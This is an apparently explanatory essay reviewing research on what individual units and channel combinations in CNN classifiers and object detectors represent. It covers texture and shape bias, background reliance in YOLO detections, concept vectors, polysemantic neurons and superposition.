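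Tartaglini and colleagues gave networks a version of this task. Each trial had an anchor image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. They ran all three through the network up to its second-to-last layer and compared the activations by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers match in pattern, regardless of their overall magnitude. If the anchor was more similar to the shape match than to the texture match, the trial counted towards shape. This method used every trial and didn't require the network to choose a category.

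Tartaglini and colleagues then faded the background texture to white in six steps. With the original images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched by shape rather than texture in only 2 per cent of trials, an even stronger texture bias than Geirhos and Michaelis had found. With a white background, it matched by shape slightly more often than by texture. Several other networks matched by shape in 70 to 80 per cent of trials, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels did so in close to 100 per cent. The pattern was very similar when they used the original classification procedure, so the background explains more of the change than the new task does.

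We should be cautious about the preference for shape, because untrained ResNet-50s with random weights showed it too. The shape match covered exactly the same pixels as the anchor, so a network could respond similarly to the two just because they overlapped. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, all the networks still chose shape more often than texture. But with unfamiliar shapes and textures, the preference weakened, and some networks preferred texture when the objects were large. When these unfamiliar objects were in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50s were at chance and the trained one was more sensitive to shape, which is better evidence that training teaches a network something about shape.

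Object size matters for R-CNN, which stretches every region to fill its input and keeps only a strip of real background around it. The closest match in these experiments is the largest size with a faded background, where ResNet-50 had a slight shape bias. Geirhos and Michaelis had also filled silhouettes with texture on a white background, and found a weaker texture bias than with style transfer. The background mattered in both studies, but they differ on which cue dominates without it. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that the earlier silhouettes erased details inside the object, such as a cat's eyes, which their own images kept.

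### Suppressing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* objects to cue conflict altogether. A network may follow the more prominent of two cues in a strange image without depending on it in ordinary ones. The paper also argues that the texture in these images brings colour and fragments of contour with it, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape. (When Geirhos and Michaelis told participants to ignore shape and click on the texture's category, they still showed a substantial shape bias, so the icons are unlikely to be the whole explanation.)

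The alternative is to weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy remains. The study used 800 photographs from 16 categories. Cutting each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupted overall shape. A 6×6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the parts of an object. Smoothing fine detail while keeping strong edges reduced texture, and converting to grey removed colour. Twenty people saw the same images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of written names. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

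| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost by far the most accuracy when the small tiles broke up local shape. The study concludes that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

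But the comparison is uneven because, by the study's own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in a photograph, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18 per cent of the shape. A small loss in performance after smoothing therefore doesn't show that texture matters less than shape, which was disrupted much more. Shuffling also adds straight edges that aren't in the original photographs, as the paper acknowledges. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, which may make the network look more robust than it is.

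Some of the disagreement is about what to call the local patterns that a standard network relies on. Geirhos and Michaelis contrast texture with global shape, and their definition of texture can include small shapes, as in the photograph of many bottles. The later study counts such shapes as local shape. Both find that a standard network can classify objects without much of their overall layout. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when the tiles of a 3×3 grid were in the wrong places.

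For single units, the size of those patterns may matter more than what we call them. The tiles are about 75 pixels wide in the 3×3 grid and 37 in the 6×6 grid. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled fifth-layer units in AlexNet use a region about 70 pixels across. The larger tiles would leave many of the patterns that activate such units intact, while the smaller ones would cut through nearly all of them. ResNet-50's units may differ, but I would expect the steep drop between the two grids if the network recognises objects from patterns of roughly that size, whether eyes, wheels or patches of spots.

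The balance also depends on the training images. The same study trained ResNet-50s on aerial photographs, where many categories, such as fields and residential areas, are texture-like. When the filter reduced texture, these networks lost much more accuracy than networks trained on ordinary photographs. A detector for aerial images might therefore have many more useful texture units than R-CNN, even with the same architecture.

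### Glossy surfaces and bright spots

Material cues need a different test, such as one that shows whether R-CNN's specular-reflection unit responds to glossy surfaces or to any small bright spot.

A highlight is a reflection of a light source, and its position depends on where the lamp and the viewer are and how the surface curves. If an image editor moves the highlight to a part of the object that faces away from the lamp, it is just as bright but tends to look like a dab of white paint, and no longer makes the surface look glossy. With computer-generated images, an experimenter can change the highlight, the lighting or the finish while keeping the object's shape fixed. Different kinds of unit should then respond differently, as the table illustrates with a shiny kettle.

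| Change to the image | Unit for gloss | Unit for bright spots | Unit for kettles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the highlight to where no lamp could cause it | weaker | about the same | about the same |
| Replace one lamp with several small ones | about the same | changes with the number and size of the spots | about the same |
| Give the kettle a matt finish | weaker | weaker | about the same |
| Show a matt box with a white sticker | silent | fires | silent |

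The matt finish alone would not show whether a unit responds to gloss or to the bright spot, because it removes both. Moving the highlight separates them. Changing the lamps tests whether the unit responds only to one familiar kind of highlight, such as the reflection of a window. The experimenter would also need to vary the object, since a unit might respond to gloss on kettles but not on cars.

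The shape and texture experiments can't replace this test. Style transfer changes a surface's grain, colour and highlights together. *Shape or Texture* also counts Broden's materials as textures when it compares its estimates with Network Dissection. The smoothing filter, by contrast, preserves strong edges, so it would probably remove wood grain but leave a large, sharp highlight in place. A network could therefore lose no accuracy on smoothed images and still depend on gloss.

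The pair method would adapt well to materials, though. Researchers could render pairs of images that share a glossy or matt finish but differ in object and lighting, then calculate each unit's correlation across the pairs. A high correlation would be good evidence that the unit responds to the material, provided the glossy images weren't also brighter on average. Girshick and colleagues wrote in their caption that the unit captures a material property, which is a reasonable guess that this experiment could check.

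### From a network's bias to its units

A network's texture bias describes its output, and the same units can produce different biases. Suppose one unit fires only on dog-shaped outlines and another only on fur. Without any change in how either unit responds, the network will classify a fur-covered cat as a dog if the upper layers give the fur unit twice as much weight as the outline unit, but not if those weights are reversed.

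Real networks show something similar. Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent, while the estimated share of shape units in its last stage rose only from 17 to 26 per cent. The estimates are too rough to compare the two changes directly, but there is no sign that most units switched from texture to shape. In AlexNet, the pooled fifth layer is nearly balanced between texture and shape, while fc7 leans towards texture, so some of the texture bias probably comes from how the upper layers combine the fifth layer's units.

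If a texture-biased network can recognise elephants from their skin alone, a row of elephant photographs is weak evidence that one of its units responds to elephants rather than to wrinkled grey surfaces. A "dog" label from Network Dissection has the same problem, because it is based on photographs in which dogs and fur appear together. Texture bias is a reason to test such labels, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, least of all for AlexNet, which has the weakest bias of the four networks that Geirhos and Michaelis compared.

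To tell whether a unit that responds to dogs relies on shape or texture, one would have to run the cue-conflict test on the unit itself, recording its activation for dog shapes with other textures and for other shapes covered in fur. The unit might fire on fur whatever the shape, or on dog shapes whatever the texture. It might also fire strongly only when both are present, and therefore weakly on every conflict image. The correlations in *Shape or Texture* could easily miss such a unit, because its response depends on a particular combination of shape and texture. Yet it might separate real dogs from fur rugs and bronze statues better than a unit that responds to either cue alone.

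## Concepts inside YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN

R-CNN stretches each proposed region to fill the network's input, so its units receive one candidate object and a thin strip of its surroundings. Later detectors run their convolutional layers once over the whole photograph, which saves a great deal of computation and means that units can respond to more of an object's surroundings.

### What changed after R-CNN

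Faster R-CNN works in two stages. Its convolutional layers produce one set of activation maps for the image, and a small network proposes regions from those maps. For each region, the detector cuts the matching rectangle out of the maps and pools it to a fixed size. Further layers then classify the object and adjust the box. SSD and YOLO skip the proposals and predict boxes and class scores directly from the maps, in a single stage.

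In both designs, activations inside an object's box can depend on pixels outside it, because receptive fields extend past the box. If a dog is jumping for a frisbee, R-CNN would crop the frisbee and lose most of the dog. In a later detector, the receptive field of a position on the frisbee may also include the dog, so a channel that responds to dogs can fire there and affect the score for "frisbee".

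Object size also matters more in later detectors than in R-CNN. R-CNN enlarges a distant car to fill the input, whereas later detectors have to recognise the car while it is still small. SSD and YOLO therefore predict from feature maps at several resolutions, using fine maps for small objects and coarse maps for large ones.

These detectors also train shared filters to classify objects and place boxes at the same time, whereas R-CNN trained its filters only to classify regions. Some units in these detectors may therefore be more useful for finding an object's edges than for identifying it.

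### Tracing one box back to its channels

An image may contain several objects, so a channel that is highly active somewhere in it may be unrelated to a particular bounding box. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) introduced L-CRP, a method for estimating how much each channel contributed to one detection, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They applied it to two single-stage detectors trained on COCO (YOLOv5m and YOLOv6s) and to two networks that label every pixel.

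L-CRP starts with the class score of the chosen box, which it treats as a quantity of "relevance". All other outputs start at zero. It then works backwards through the layers and divides the relevance of each unit (here, one position of a channel) among the units that fed into it:

R<sub>i←j</sub> = (z<sub>ij</sub> / z<sub>j</sub>) R<sub>j</sub>

Here R<sub>j</sub> is the relevance of unit j, z<sub>ij</sub> is the amount unit i contributed to unit j's input, and z<sub>j</sub> is the sum of all contributions to that input. The relevance of unit i is the total relevance it receives from the units above it.

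If a unit with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 6, 3 and 1, the units that supplied them get relevances of 6, 3 and 1. If it instead received 51 and −50, which add up to 1, the rule assigns 510 and −500. Large values that nearly cancel make the results noisy, so Dreyer and colleagues compare several variants. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, and LRP-z<sup>+</sup> ignores negative ones.

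A channel's relevance is the sum of the relevance at all its positions. To find where in the photograph this relevance comes from, L-CRP discards the relevance of every other channel in the layer and propagates the rest back to the pixels. This produces a heatmap for one channel and one box.

To illustrate a channel, Dreyer and colleagues collect the images in which it is most relevant, rather than most active, and crop them to the part the heatmap highlights. This leaves out images in which the channel is active but doesn't contribute to the detection. The examples still come only from the top of a ranking, like those in R-CNN's six rows.

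For one sheep that YOLOv5 detected, one of the two most relevant channels in a layer responded to bright fur, and the other to a face seen from the front with ears sticking out on either side. This detection therefore used both kinds of unit that Girshick and colleagues described, those that respond to textures and those that respond to parts of objects.

Because L-CRP propagates relevance only from the class score, a channel that helps position the box but not classify the object receives none. Agrawal and colleagues found that position is important for detection, so L-CRP may miss much of what a detector's units do.

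### How many channels does a detection use?

Dreyer and colleagues tested the relevance scores by setting a layer's channels to zero, starting with the most relevant, and recording how far the class score fell. In a second test, they set all the layer's channels to zero and restored them in the same order. They used 100 random detections and about 20 layers in each network. In the table, higher scores for removing and restoring mean a better ranking of channels by importance. The last column gives the share of a layer's channels that accounts for 80 per cent of the total. Each cell lists YOLOv5 first and YOLOv6 second.

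| Channels ranked by | Removing | Restoring | Channels for 80% of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (LRP-ε) | 2.39 / 1.45 | 2.78 / 1.37 | 35.1% / 22.5% |
| Relevance (LRP-γ) | 2.02 / 1.34 | 2.60 / 1.72 | 41.5% / 17.8% |
| Relevance (LRP-z<sup>+</sup>) | 1.85 / 1.20 | 2.46 / 1.65 | 53.0% / 21.9% |
| Gradient | 1.81 / 1.09 | 2.38 / 1.19 | 37.0% / 27.3% |
| Highest activation | 1.46 / 0.83 | 2.15 / 1.15 | 68.3% / 44.4% |
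| Average activation | 1.43 / 1.00 | 2.09 / 1.35 | 54.3% / 49.2% |

All three versions of relevance beat both activation rankings in every test, though in one case only by 1.37 to 1.35. How strongly a channel activates is therefore a poor guide to how much a detection depends on it. Zeiler and Fergus's examples suggested the same for classifiers.

The last column suggests that detections draw on many channels. Even the lowest figure, 17.8 per cent, would be about 91 channels in a layer of 512. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' conclusion that most classes rely on a distributed code with a few highly selective units. However, the share depends heavily on which of the three versions of relevance is used. For YOLOv5, it ranges from 35 to 53 per cent.

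### Scoring a channel's reliance on background

L-CRP's heatmaps also show whether a channel's contribution comes from the object or from its surroundings. For each detection of a class, Dreyer and colleagues divide the channel's positive relevance outside the object's box by its total positive relevance. They average this fraction over many detections to get the channel's context score. If a heatmap for a frisbee has a positive relevance of 30 inside the box and 70 outside it, the fraction for that detection is 0.7.

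Activation maps are less suitable than L-CRP heatmaps for showing what a single detection depends on. For example, one channel in a late layer of YOLOv6 responds to the spotted skin of giraffes. In a photograph of several giraffes, it responds to all of them, so its activation map makes the detection of one giraffe appear to depend heavily on the background. The L-CRP heatmap for that detection stays much closer to the giraffe inside the bounding box.

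The same channel can represent the object for one class and the background for another. Dreyer and colleagues found a channel that responds to a wave-like texture in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. The label "texture unit" doesn't show whether the texture is part of the object, as with birds, or part of its surroundings, as with boats. Other channels in the layer help to detect people by responding to things they are often photographed with, such as kites, horses and splashing water.

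To check the context scores, Dreyer and colleagues altered the backgrounds of 60 detections with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed.

| Context score based on | Correlation, YOLOv5 | Correlation, YOLOv6 | Typical error, all four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP heatmap | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Relevance within the layer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Activation within the layer | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

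Activations rank the channels almost as well, but they greatly exaggerate how much the channels rely on background. For YOLOv6, the heatmaps have only a small advantage over relevance within the layer. The test is a fairly weak check of whether background affects detections, because it measures changes in relevance instead of changes in the detector's output. Context scores and changes in relevance come from the same kind of calculation, so they could agree even if that calculation were misleading.

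### Removing dogs and surfers

Dreyer and colleagues therefore also tested the output directly. They noticed that dog channels contributed to YOLOv6's detection of a frisbee. When they painted the dog out of the photograph, the detector missed the frisbee.

They then left the photographs unchanged and set three dog channels to zero. The frisbee's class score fell by about 6 per cent in photographs with a dog, but did not change significantly in photographs without one. The second result is less informative than it looks, because dog channels are probably almost inactive when there is no dog, so setting them to zero would change little whatever the detector used them for. A better control would be to set to zero three equally active channels that L-CRP scores as irrelevant to the frisbee.

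A 6 per cent drop also seems small compared with a missed detection. Other channels may carry information about the dog, as redundant units do in classifiers, or the detector may have been barely confident enough to report that frisbee. Painting out the dog could also have changed the image in other ways.

Removing person channels reduced surfboard scores more than removing surfboard channels reduced person scores. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, in which 97 per cent of surfboards appear with a person but only 5 per cent of people appear with a surfboard. They show four photographs in which setting three of the layer's 512 channels to zero made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard. These are selected examples, so they show that a detection can depend on a few background channels, but not how often it does.

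An accurate label may therefore say little about which detections a unit supports, since a good dog unit can also help to find frisbees.

### Legs, heads and torsos

Other studies start from a concept and look for the channels that represent it, usually in combination. Schwalbe adapted one such method to large detectors in 2021, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022). *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) then tested how reliably concepts can be found in ten layers each of YOLOv5s, SSD and a Faster R-CNN, all trained on COCO.

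To avoid labelling parts by hand, they ran an algorithm that finds activation patterns that recur across photographs of people. They inspected 30 of these patterns in YOLOv5 and kept three, which matched legs, heads and torsos. For each one, they saved 100 image patches and pasted one to five at a time onto random noise.

A linear classifier then learned to tell images of one body part from images of the other two. Its weights form a concept vector, which records how much each input counts for or against the concept. Mikriukov and colleagues trained each classifier 15 times from different starting conditions. They define stability as the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, multiplied by the average cosine similarity between the 15 vectors, which measures how closely their directions match.

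They compared three kinds of input. The first averages each channel over all positions, so it records which channels were active but not where. The second averages over channels, so it records only where the layer was active. The third keeps every channel at every position. The table gives stability in the layer where the first kind did best.

| Detector | Channels only | Positions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
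| YOLOv5s | 0.915 | 0.288 | 0.538 |
| SSD | 0.909 | 0.307 | 0.517 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.882 | 0.357 | 0.557 |

Mikriukov and colleagues take the poor results for positions as support for the view that channels, or combinations of them, encode concepts. That seems right for identifying a body part, but the test put position at a disadvantage because a pasted leg can appear where a head might have been, so its location is little help in identifying it. Position may still matter for fitting a bounding box. Keeping both channel and position information probably lowered stability because it adds a very large number of weights to classifiers trained on only 80 examples per concept.

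All 15 runs used the same trained detector, so a stability of 0.915 shows that the search for a concept is repeatable in that network. A second YOLOv5, trained from a different starting point, might represent heads with different channels. Stability also doesn't measure how many channels a concept needs, since a vector could be equally stable with one large weight or a hundred small ones.

A concept vector can also help test how a detector uses a concept. Mikriukov and colleagues calculated whether the class score of a box would rise or fall if the layer's activations moved slightly in the vector's direction. They repeated the calculation with noise added to the image and averaged the results. In every YOLOv5 layer they tested, the calculations with and without noise agreed on the direction of the effect in at least 91 per cent of 2,136 cases. The calculation works even for an object the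 detector missed, because the detector's raw output usually includes a low-scoring box there that a later step discards.

In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) asked whether the three detectors learn the same concepts. They searched each detector separately for recurring patterns, then measured how much the areas where those patterns were active overlapped between detectors. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the best-matching layers shared five patterns: hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. On COCO photographs of people, they found matches for legs, heads and background, but some patterns had no counterpart, and some made no sense to a person.

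Faces occupy much the same place in each of these photographs, so two patterns that both fire near the top will overlap even if one responds to hair and the other to foreheads. This makes the matches on faces less impressive, as does the fact that these layers were the best matches out of many.

A second test avoids the problem of overlap. Mikriukov and colleagues measured how closely the activations for 200 COCO photographs matched a concept vector in each layer, then compared the results between detectors. Layers at a similar relative depth agreed most. The Faster R-CNN backbone was an exception, since it seemed to represent the same information near the beginning and in the middle. This is fair evidence that different detectors develop similar concepts at similar stages, but the test compared combinations of channels, so one detector could still represent heads mostly with a single channel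 and another with forty.

### Near cars and distant cars

One vector for "car" assumes that a network represents all cars in roughly the same way. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, tested this by fitting a separate vector to each image. They studied six networks, including YOLOv5s and DETR, a detector that adds a transformer to a convolutional backbone. For each image x, they looked for weights v<sub>k</sub> such that the weighted sum of the layer's activation maps,

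Σ<sub>k</sub> v<sub>k</sub> f<sub>k</sub>(x),

reproduces the outline of the object as closely as possible. A single unit is the special case in which every weight but one is zero.

The vectors for cars formed separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. R-CNN's warping would have hidden much of this difference by making all the cars about the same size. In a later detector, a unit that responds only to distant cars may look unselective in a test on all cars, even though it detects distant cars very reliably.

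In an early transformer layer of DETR, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped, as did those for bicycles and motorcycles. Some of this overlap may come from the labels, because people sometimes mark the same vehicle as both a car and a truck.

A map's resolution also affects what can be found in it. In the last layer of YOLOv5's backbone, which has the coarsest map and supplies the detection head for very large objects, the search failed completely for 22.2 per cent of objects, compared with 0.4 to 5.3 per cent in the other seven layers. When Mikriukov and colleagues compared the outlines on a grid twice as fine in each direction, the failures in the coarse layer fell to 6.5 per cent, so much of that layer's apparent weakness came from the measurement.

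In those other seven layers, the average IoU between the weighted sum and the object's outline was between 0.59 and 0.70. These scores are far higher than those of single units in Network Dissection, but the two aren't comparable because each vector here was fitted and scored on the same image. With so many weights to adjust, some combination of channels might trace almost any shape. Fitting vectors to random outlines would show how much of the score reflects what the detector has learned.

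Finding a combination of filters for a concept also does not show whether the detector uses it. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) first finds such a combination for a chosen concept, then tests whether the detector uses it.

### Textures and materials

No one seems to have directly counted the texture or material units in a current detector. Dreyer and colleagues show YOLO channels for fur, giraffe skin and waves, but they don't say how many such channels there are. In their comparison of local vectors, Mikriukov and colleagues use Network Dissection's one-channel approach as a baseline for YOLOv5 and DETR, but only for objects such as people, vehicles and animals.

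The stability study tested three textures (stripes, zigzags and dots), but only in classifiers. The best stability scores for these textures, using channels only, were between 0.876 and 0.900, close to those for body parts in the detectors. A texture's concept vector can therefore be as repeatable as a body part's, though this comparison is between different networks as well as different concepts.

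The closest use of Network Dissection on textures is in *DBAT* (2023), a study of networks that label each pixel by its material. DBAT's own network had many texture units, and the study concludes that the network relies on texture to recognise materials. But an EfficientNet trained on the same task had almost none. The paper suggests that this network recognises objects and gives each one its usual material, which works well enough because the datasets label only some of the pixels. So we can't infer how many texture units a detector has from the task it performs.

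Concept counts from classifiers are not a safe substitute for counts from detectors. SSD uses a VGG backbone, and Bau and colleagues found that units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of different concepts, not of the units that respond to each. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' results for VGG-16 suggest that training for detection could also change these counts.

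## Units with mixed responses, and directions instead of units

A layer can have mixed responses because some of its units respond to concepts and others to textures, or because single units respond to both. Girshick and colleagues describe R-CNN's fifth layer as a combination of class-tuned units and a distributed code for properties such as texture, but they also report a single unit that responds to both dog faces and dot arrays.

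Counts of labelled units can hide whether each unit responds to one kind of concept or several. Suppose that 100 units in a layer respond only to objects and 50 only to textures. In another layer, all 150 units respond to both, but 100 match an object slightly better and the other 50 match a texture better. Network Dissection gives each unit one label, so it would report the same totals for both layers. If a "texture" unit were removed, the first layer would lose some information about textures, but the second would lose some information about objects as well.

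A mixed unit is harder for people to interpret, but it need not hinder the detector. Girshick and colleagues point out that the next layer, fc6, can model a large set of compositions of the fifth layer's features. One unit's output can therefore help clarify what another unit's output means.

### Why might one unit respond to dogs and dots?

The unit may have a single preference that covers both. A dog's eyes and nose are three dark, round spots on lighter fur, and a dot array is a similar pattern with more spots. One could test this by painting out the eyes and nose in photographs of dogs and leaving the ears, muzzle and fur. If this explanation is right, the unit should nearly stop responding to the dogs. It should also respond to other things with a few dark spots, such as a bowling ball with its finger holes showing, and respond weakly to a black dog, whose eyes and nose hardly stand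 out.

Alternatively, training may have attached two unrelated features to one unit. Its response to dogs would depend on something that dots lack, such as the shape of the muzzle, and would mostly remain after the painting-out. Another test is to examine the unit's inputs. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits a mixed unit by identifying the circuits, or groups of connected lower-layer units, behind its different responses. If dogs and dots excite R-CNN's unit through different fourth-layer channels, that would favour two features, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because a glossy eye and a printed dot could also excite a general dark-spot unit through different channels.

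The pattern could also be an artefact of looking only at the top 16 of 10 million regions. The unit might respond almost as strongly to gravel, leaves and brickwork, and dogs and dots might rank highest only because the test photographs happen to include some extreme examples of them. One could check this by having people label regions drawn at random from several levels of activation, without telling them the level. Dogs and dots should become steadily more common as activation rises if the unit is specific to them, but if the pair is an artefact, other things should outnumber them just below the top.

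*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) automates part of this work with an index that measures whether a unit's top activations fall into distinct groups. The index multiplies three scores: how well separated the groups are, how well they match labelled categories, and how much they differ in meaning according to CLIP. Gupta and Kumar calibrate each score against the values expected by chance, because a clustering algorithm will find groups in almost any set of images. In a ResNet-50, later layers scored substantially higher than earlier ones.

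That trend may partly reflect what the index can detect. A unit that mixes two kinds of edge has no nameable groups, so it will score low however mixed it is. R-CNN's unit might score low too, because a group of dot patterns would match none of the index's labels. These come from Tiny-ImageNet, whose categories are mostly objects and animals. The index also starts from top activations, so it can't rule out an artefact of the ranking.

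A shared cause is the simplest explanation for R-CNN's unit, because dog faces really do contain dark spots, but it remains a guess.

### Cats and cars

A shared cause is harder to find for the best-known mixed unit, which is in InceptionV1 and responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars (Olah and colleagues, 2020, *Zoom In*). To test for a shared property, researchers generated many different images that strongly activate the unit, and the images contained only cats and cars, according to *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article by AISafety.info. If the unit detected something like sleekness, some of the images should also have contained snakes or ferrets.

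This is fairly good evidence against sleekness, but weaker evidence that there is no shared cause, because a network could respond to a pattern that people have no word for and would not think to look for. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, later argued in a 2026 essay that seemingly mixed neurons often detect one coherent pattern. The paper itself treats a concept as a set of inputs. By that definition, whatever activates a unit is a concept, and the unit is mixed only relative to human vocabulary.

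That definition is consistent, but every unit counts as pure under it, so it can't show whether dogs and dots activate the unit through a shared visual feature. The painting-out test can still answer that question, because the two explanations predict different activations for the same photograph.

*Zoom In* also describes how a network may come to have mixed units. One layer of InceptionV1 has a car unit, which combines the outputs of units for wheels, windows and car bodies. The next layer spreads this information over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units and does little harm, because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place and later layers can usually determine which is present. If they are right, the mixture isn't a failure to separate cars from dogs, since the earlier layer had already done so.

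### Pure directions in mixed units

Two units are enough to show how a network can recover separate features from mixed responses. Let d be the strength of the evidence for a dog in an image, and t the strength of the evidence for dots. The units compute

u<sub>1</sub> = d + t and u<sub>2</sub> = d − t

If we plot each image as a point with coordinates (u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>), more evidence for a dog moves the point in the direction (1, 1), and more evidence for dots moves it in the direction (1, −1). The next layer can recover both quantities with weighted sums:

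d = (u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>) / 2 and t = (u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>2</sub>) / 2

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered d | Recovered t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dots | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog on a dotted blanket | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds equally to a dog and to dots, so it looks mixed, although each direction represents only one of the two. Unit 2 is more misleading. Its top-ranked images would all show dogs, so it would look like a dog unit, but it doesn't respond to a dog lying on a dotted blanket.

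Unlike these units, R-CNN's can't go below zero. If we replace the negative value in the table with zero, dots give (1, 0) and a dog on a dotted blanket gives (2, 0). The next layer then can't distinguish the dog on the blanket from a very strong pattern of dots. A third unit that computes t − d would restore the missing information. It is therefore possible to read directions in a layer like pool5, but doing so may take more units than there are features.

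In its rotation test, Network Dissection found that random mixtures of channels match concepts worse than the channels themselves do, but it didn't test well-chosen mixtures like these.

### More features than units

The example has mixed units even though its two units are enough for each of its two features to have its own. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that are not quite independent. A mixed unit is therefore not enough to show superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, is about this distinction.

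Suppose that two units have to represent dogs, dots and text. The best they can do is to point the three directions as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees to one another:

dog = (1, 0), dots = (−0.5, 0.87), text = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the products.

| Image contains | Dog reading | Dots reading | Text reading |
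|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dog and dots | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Dog, dots and text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the readings are perfect after the network sets negative values to zero. When two are present, the network still identifies the right features, but at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and the network detects nothing. Superposition therefore works well for features that seldom occur together, which fits the explanation in *Zoom In* for why cars could share units with dogs.

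In a layer with 256 channels, many more than 256 directions can be nearly perpendicular, so the interference between any two of them can be much smaller than in this example. The hypothesis would explain how a detector can distinguish more things than it has units, but it doesn't predict that dogs in particular will share a unit with dots.

### Clustering the activity of a layer

If concepts correspond to combinations of channels, one way to find them is to look for recurring combinations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, did this in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They cropped photographs of six kinds of vehicle to the vehicle itself and ran them through the network. At each position in the output of the fourth pooling layer, they recorded the activations of all 512 channels as a vector. They scaled the vectors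 to the same length and grouped them with k-means, which divides points into groups around central values. After merging similar groups, they had between 176 and 257 for each kind of vehicle, and they call these groups visual concepts.

A visual concept detects a part wherever the list of activations is close enough to the group's centre. Wang and colleagues tested how well visual concepts, single filters and classifiers trained on labelled examples could find keypoints that people had marked, such as wheels and headlights. For each keypoint, they used the filter or visual concept with the highest AP. The table gives the mean AP over keypoints.

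| Vehicle | Best single filter | Best visual concept | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 |
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 |
| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 |
| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 |

Visual concepts scored higher than single filters for every vehicle, by 4 to 10 points, but not for every keypoint. For the nose of an aeroplane, the best filter scored 41 and the best visual concept 21. The trained classifiers scored higher still, so the layer contains a good deal of information about parts that neither single filters nor visual concepts capture.

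The comparison isn't quite even. Wang and colleagues found a separate set of visual concepts for each kind of vehicle, so those for cars only had to distinguish parts of cars, while the filters came from a network trained on all 1000 ImageNet categories. But the filters also had an advantage, because there were 512 to choose from and fewer visual concepts. Even with only 64 clusters, the visual concepts scored 40 for cars, slightly above the best filters' 38.

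Scaling the lists to the same length was essential. For cars, 512 clusters scored 48 with scaling but only 35 without it, worse than single filters. Wang and colleagues infer that the direction of a layer's response, not its magnitude, carries the visual information. This agrees with Agrawal and colleagues' finding that a detector loses little accuracy when every positive activation is set to 1, although scaling, unlike that change, keeps the channels' relative strengths and removes only the overall strength at a position.

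Wang and colleagues also judged how alike the image patches in each group looked. About 70 per cent of the visual concepts were visually consistent, compared with about 30 per cent of the filters. These are the researchers' own rough estimates, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Many visual concepts still had mixed responses, detecting two or three labelled parts. These parts usually looked alike, such as the side and front windows of a car, and in those cases the similarity explains the mixed response well. Other visual concepts responded to the background, including sky, railway tracks and trees.

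A follow-up, *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), shows that one can modify the network to give each visual concept its own new neuron. Whether one finds "a unit for wheels" depends partly on which layer one examines, because a combination of channels in one layer can be a single unit in the next.

Clustering assigns each position to only one group, so it can't count the face of a spotted dog as both a dog face and spots. The face has to go in the group for dog faces, the group for spots, or a separate group of its own.

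### Fitting a direction to a concept

Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec (2018) starts from concepts that people have already outlined, using the same labelled images as Network Dissection. Instead of looking for one matching channel, it learns a weight for every channel, so that a weighted sum of their thresholded activation maps reproduces the outline:

M(x) = σ(Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> B<sub>k</sub>(x))

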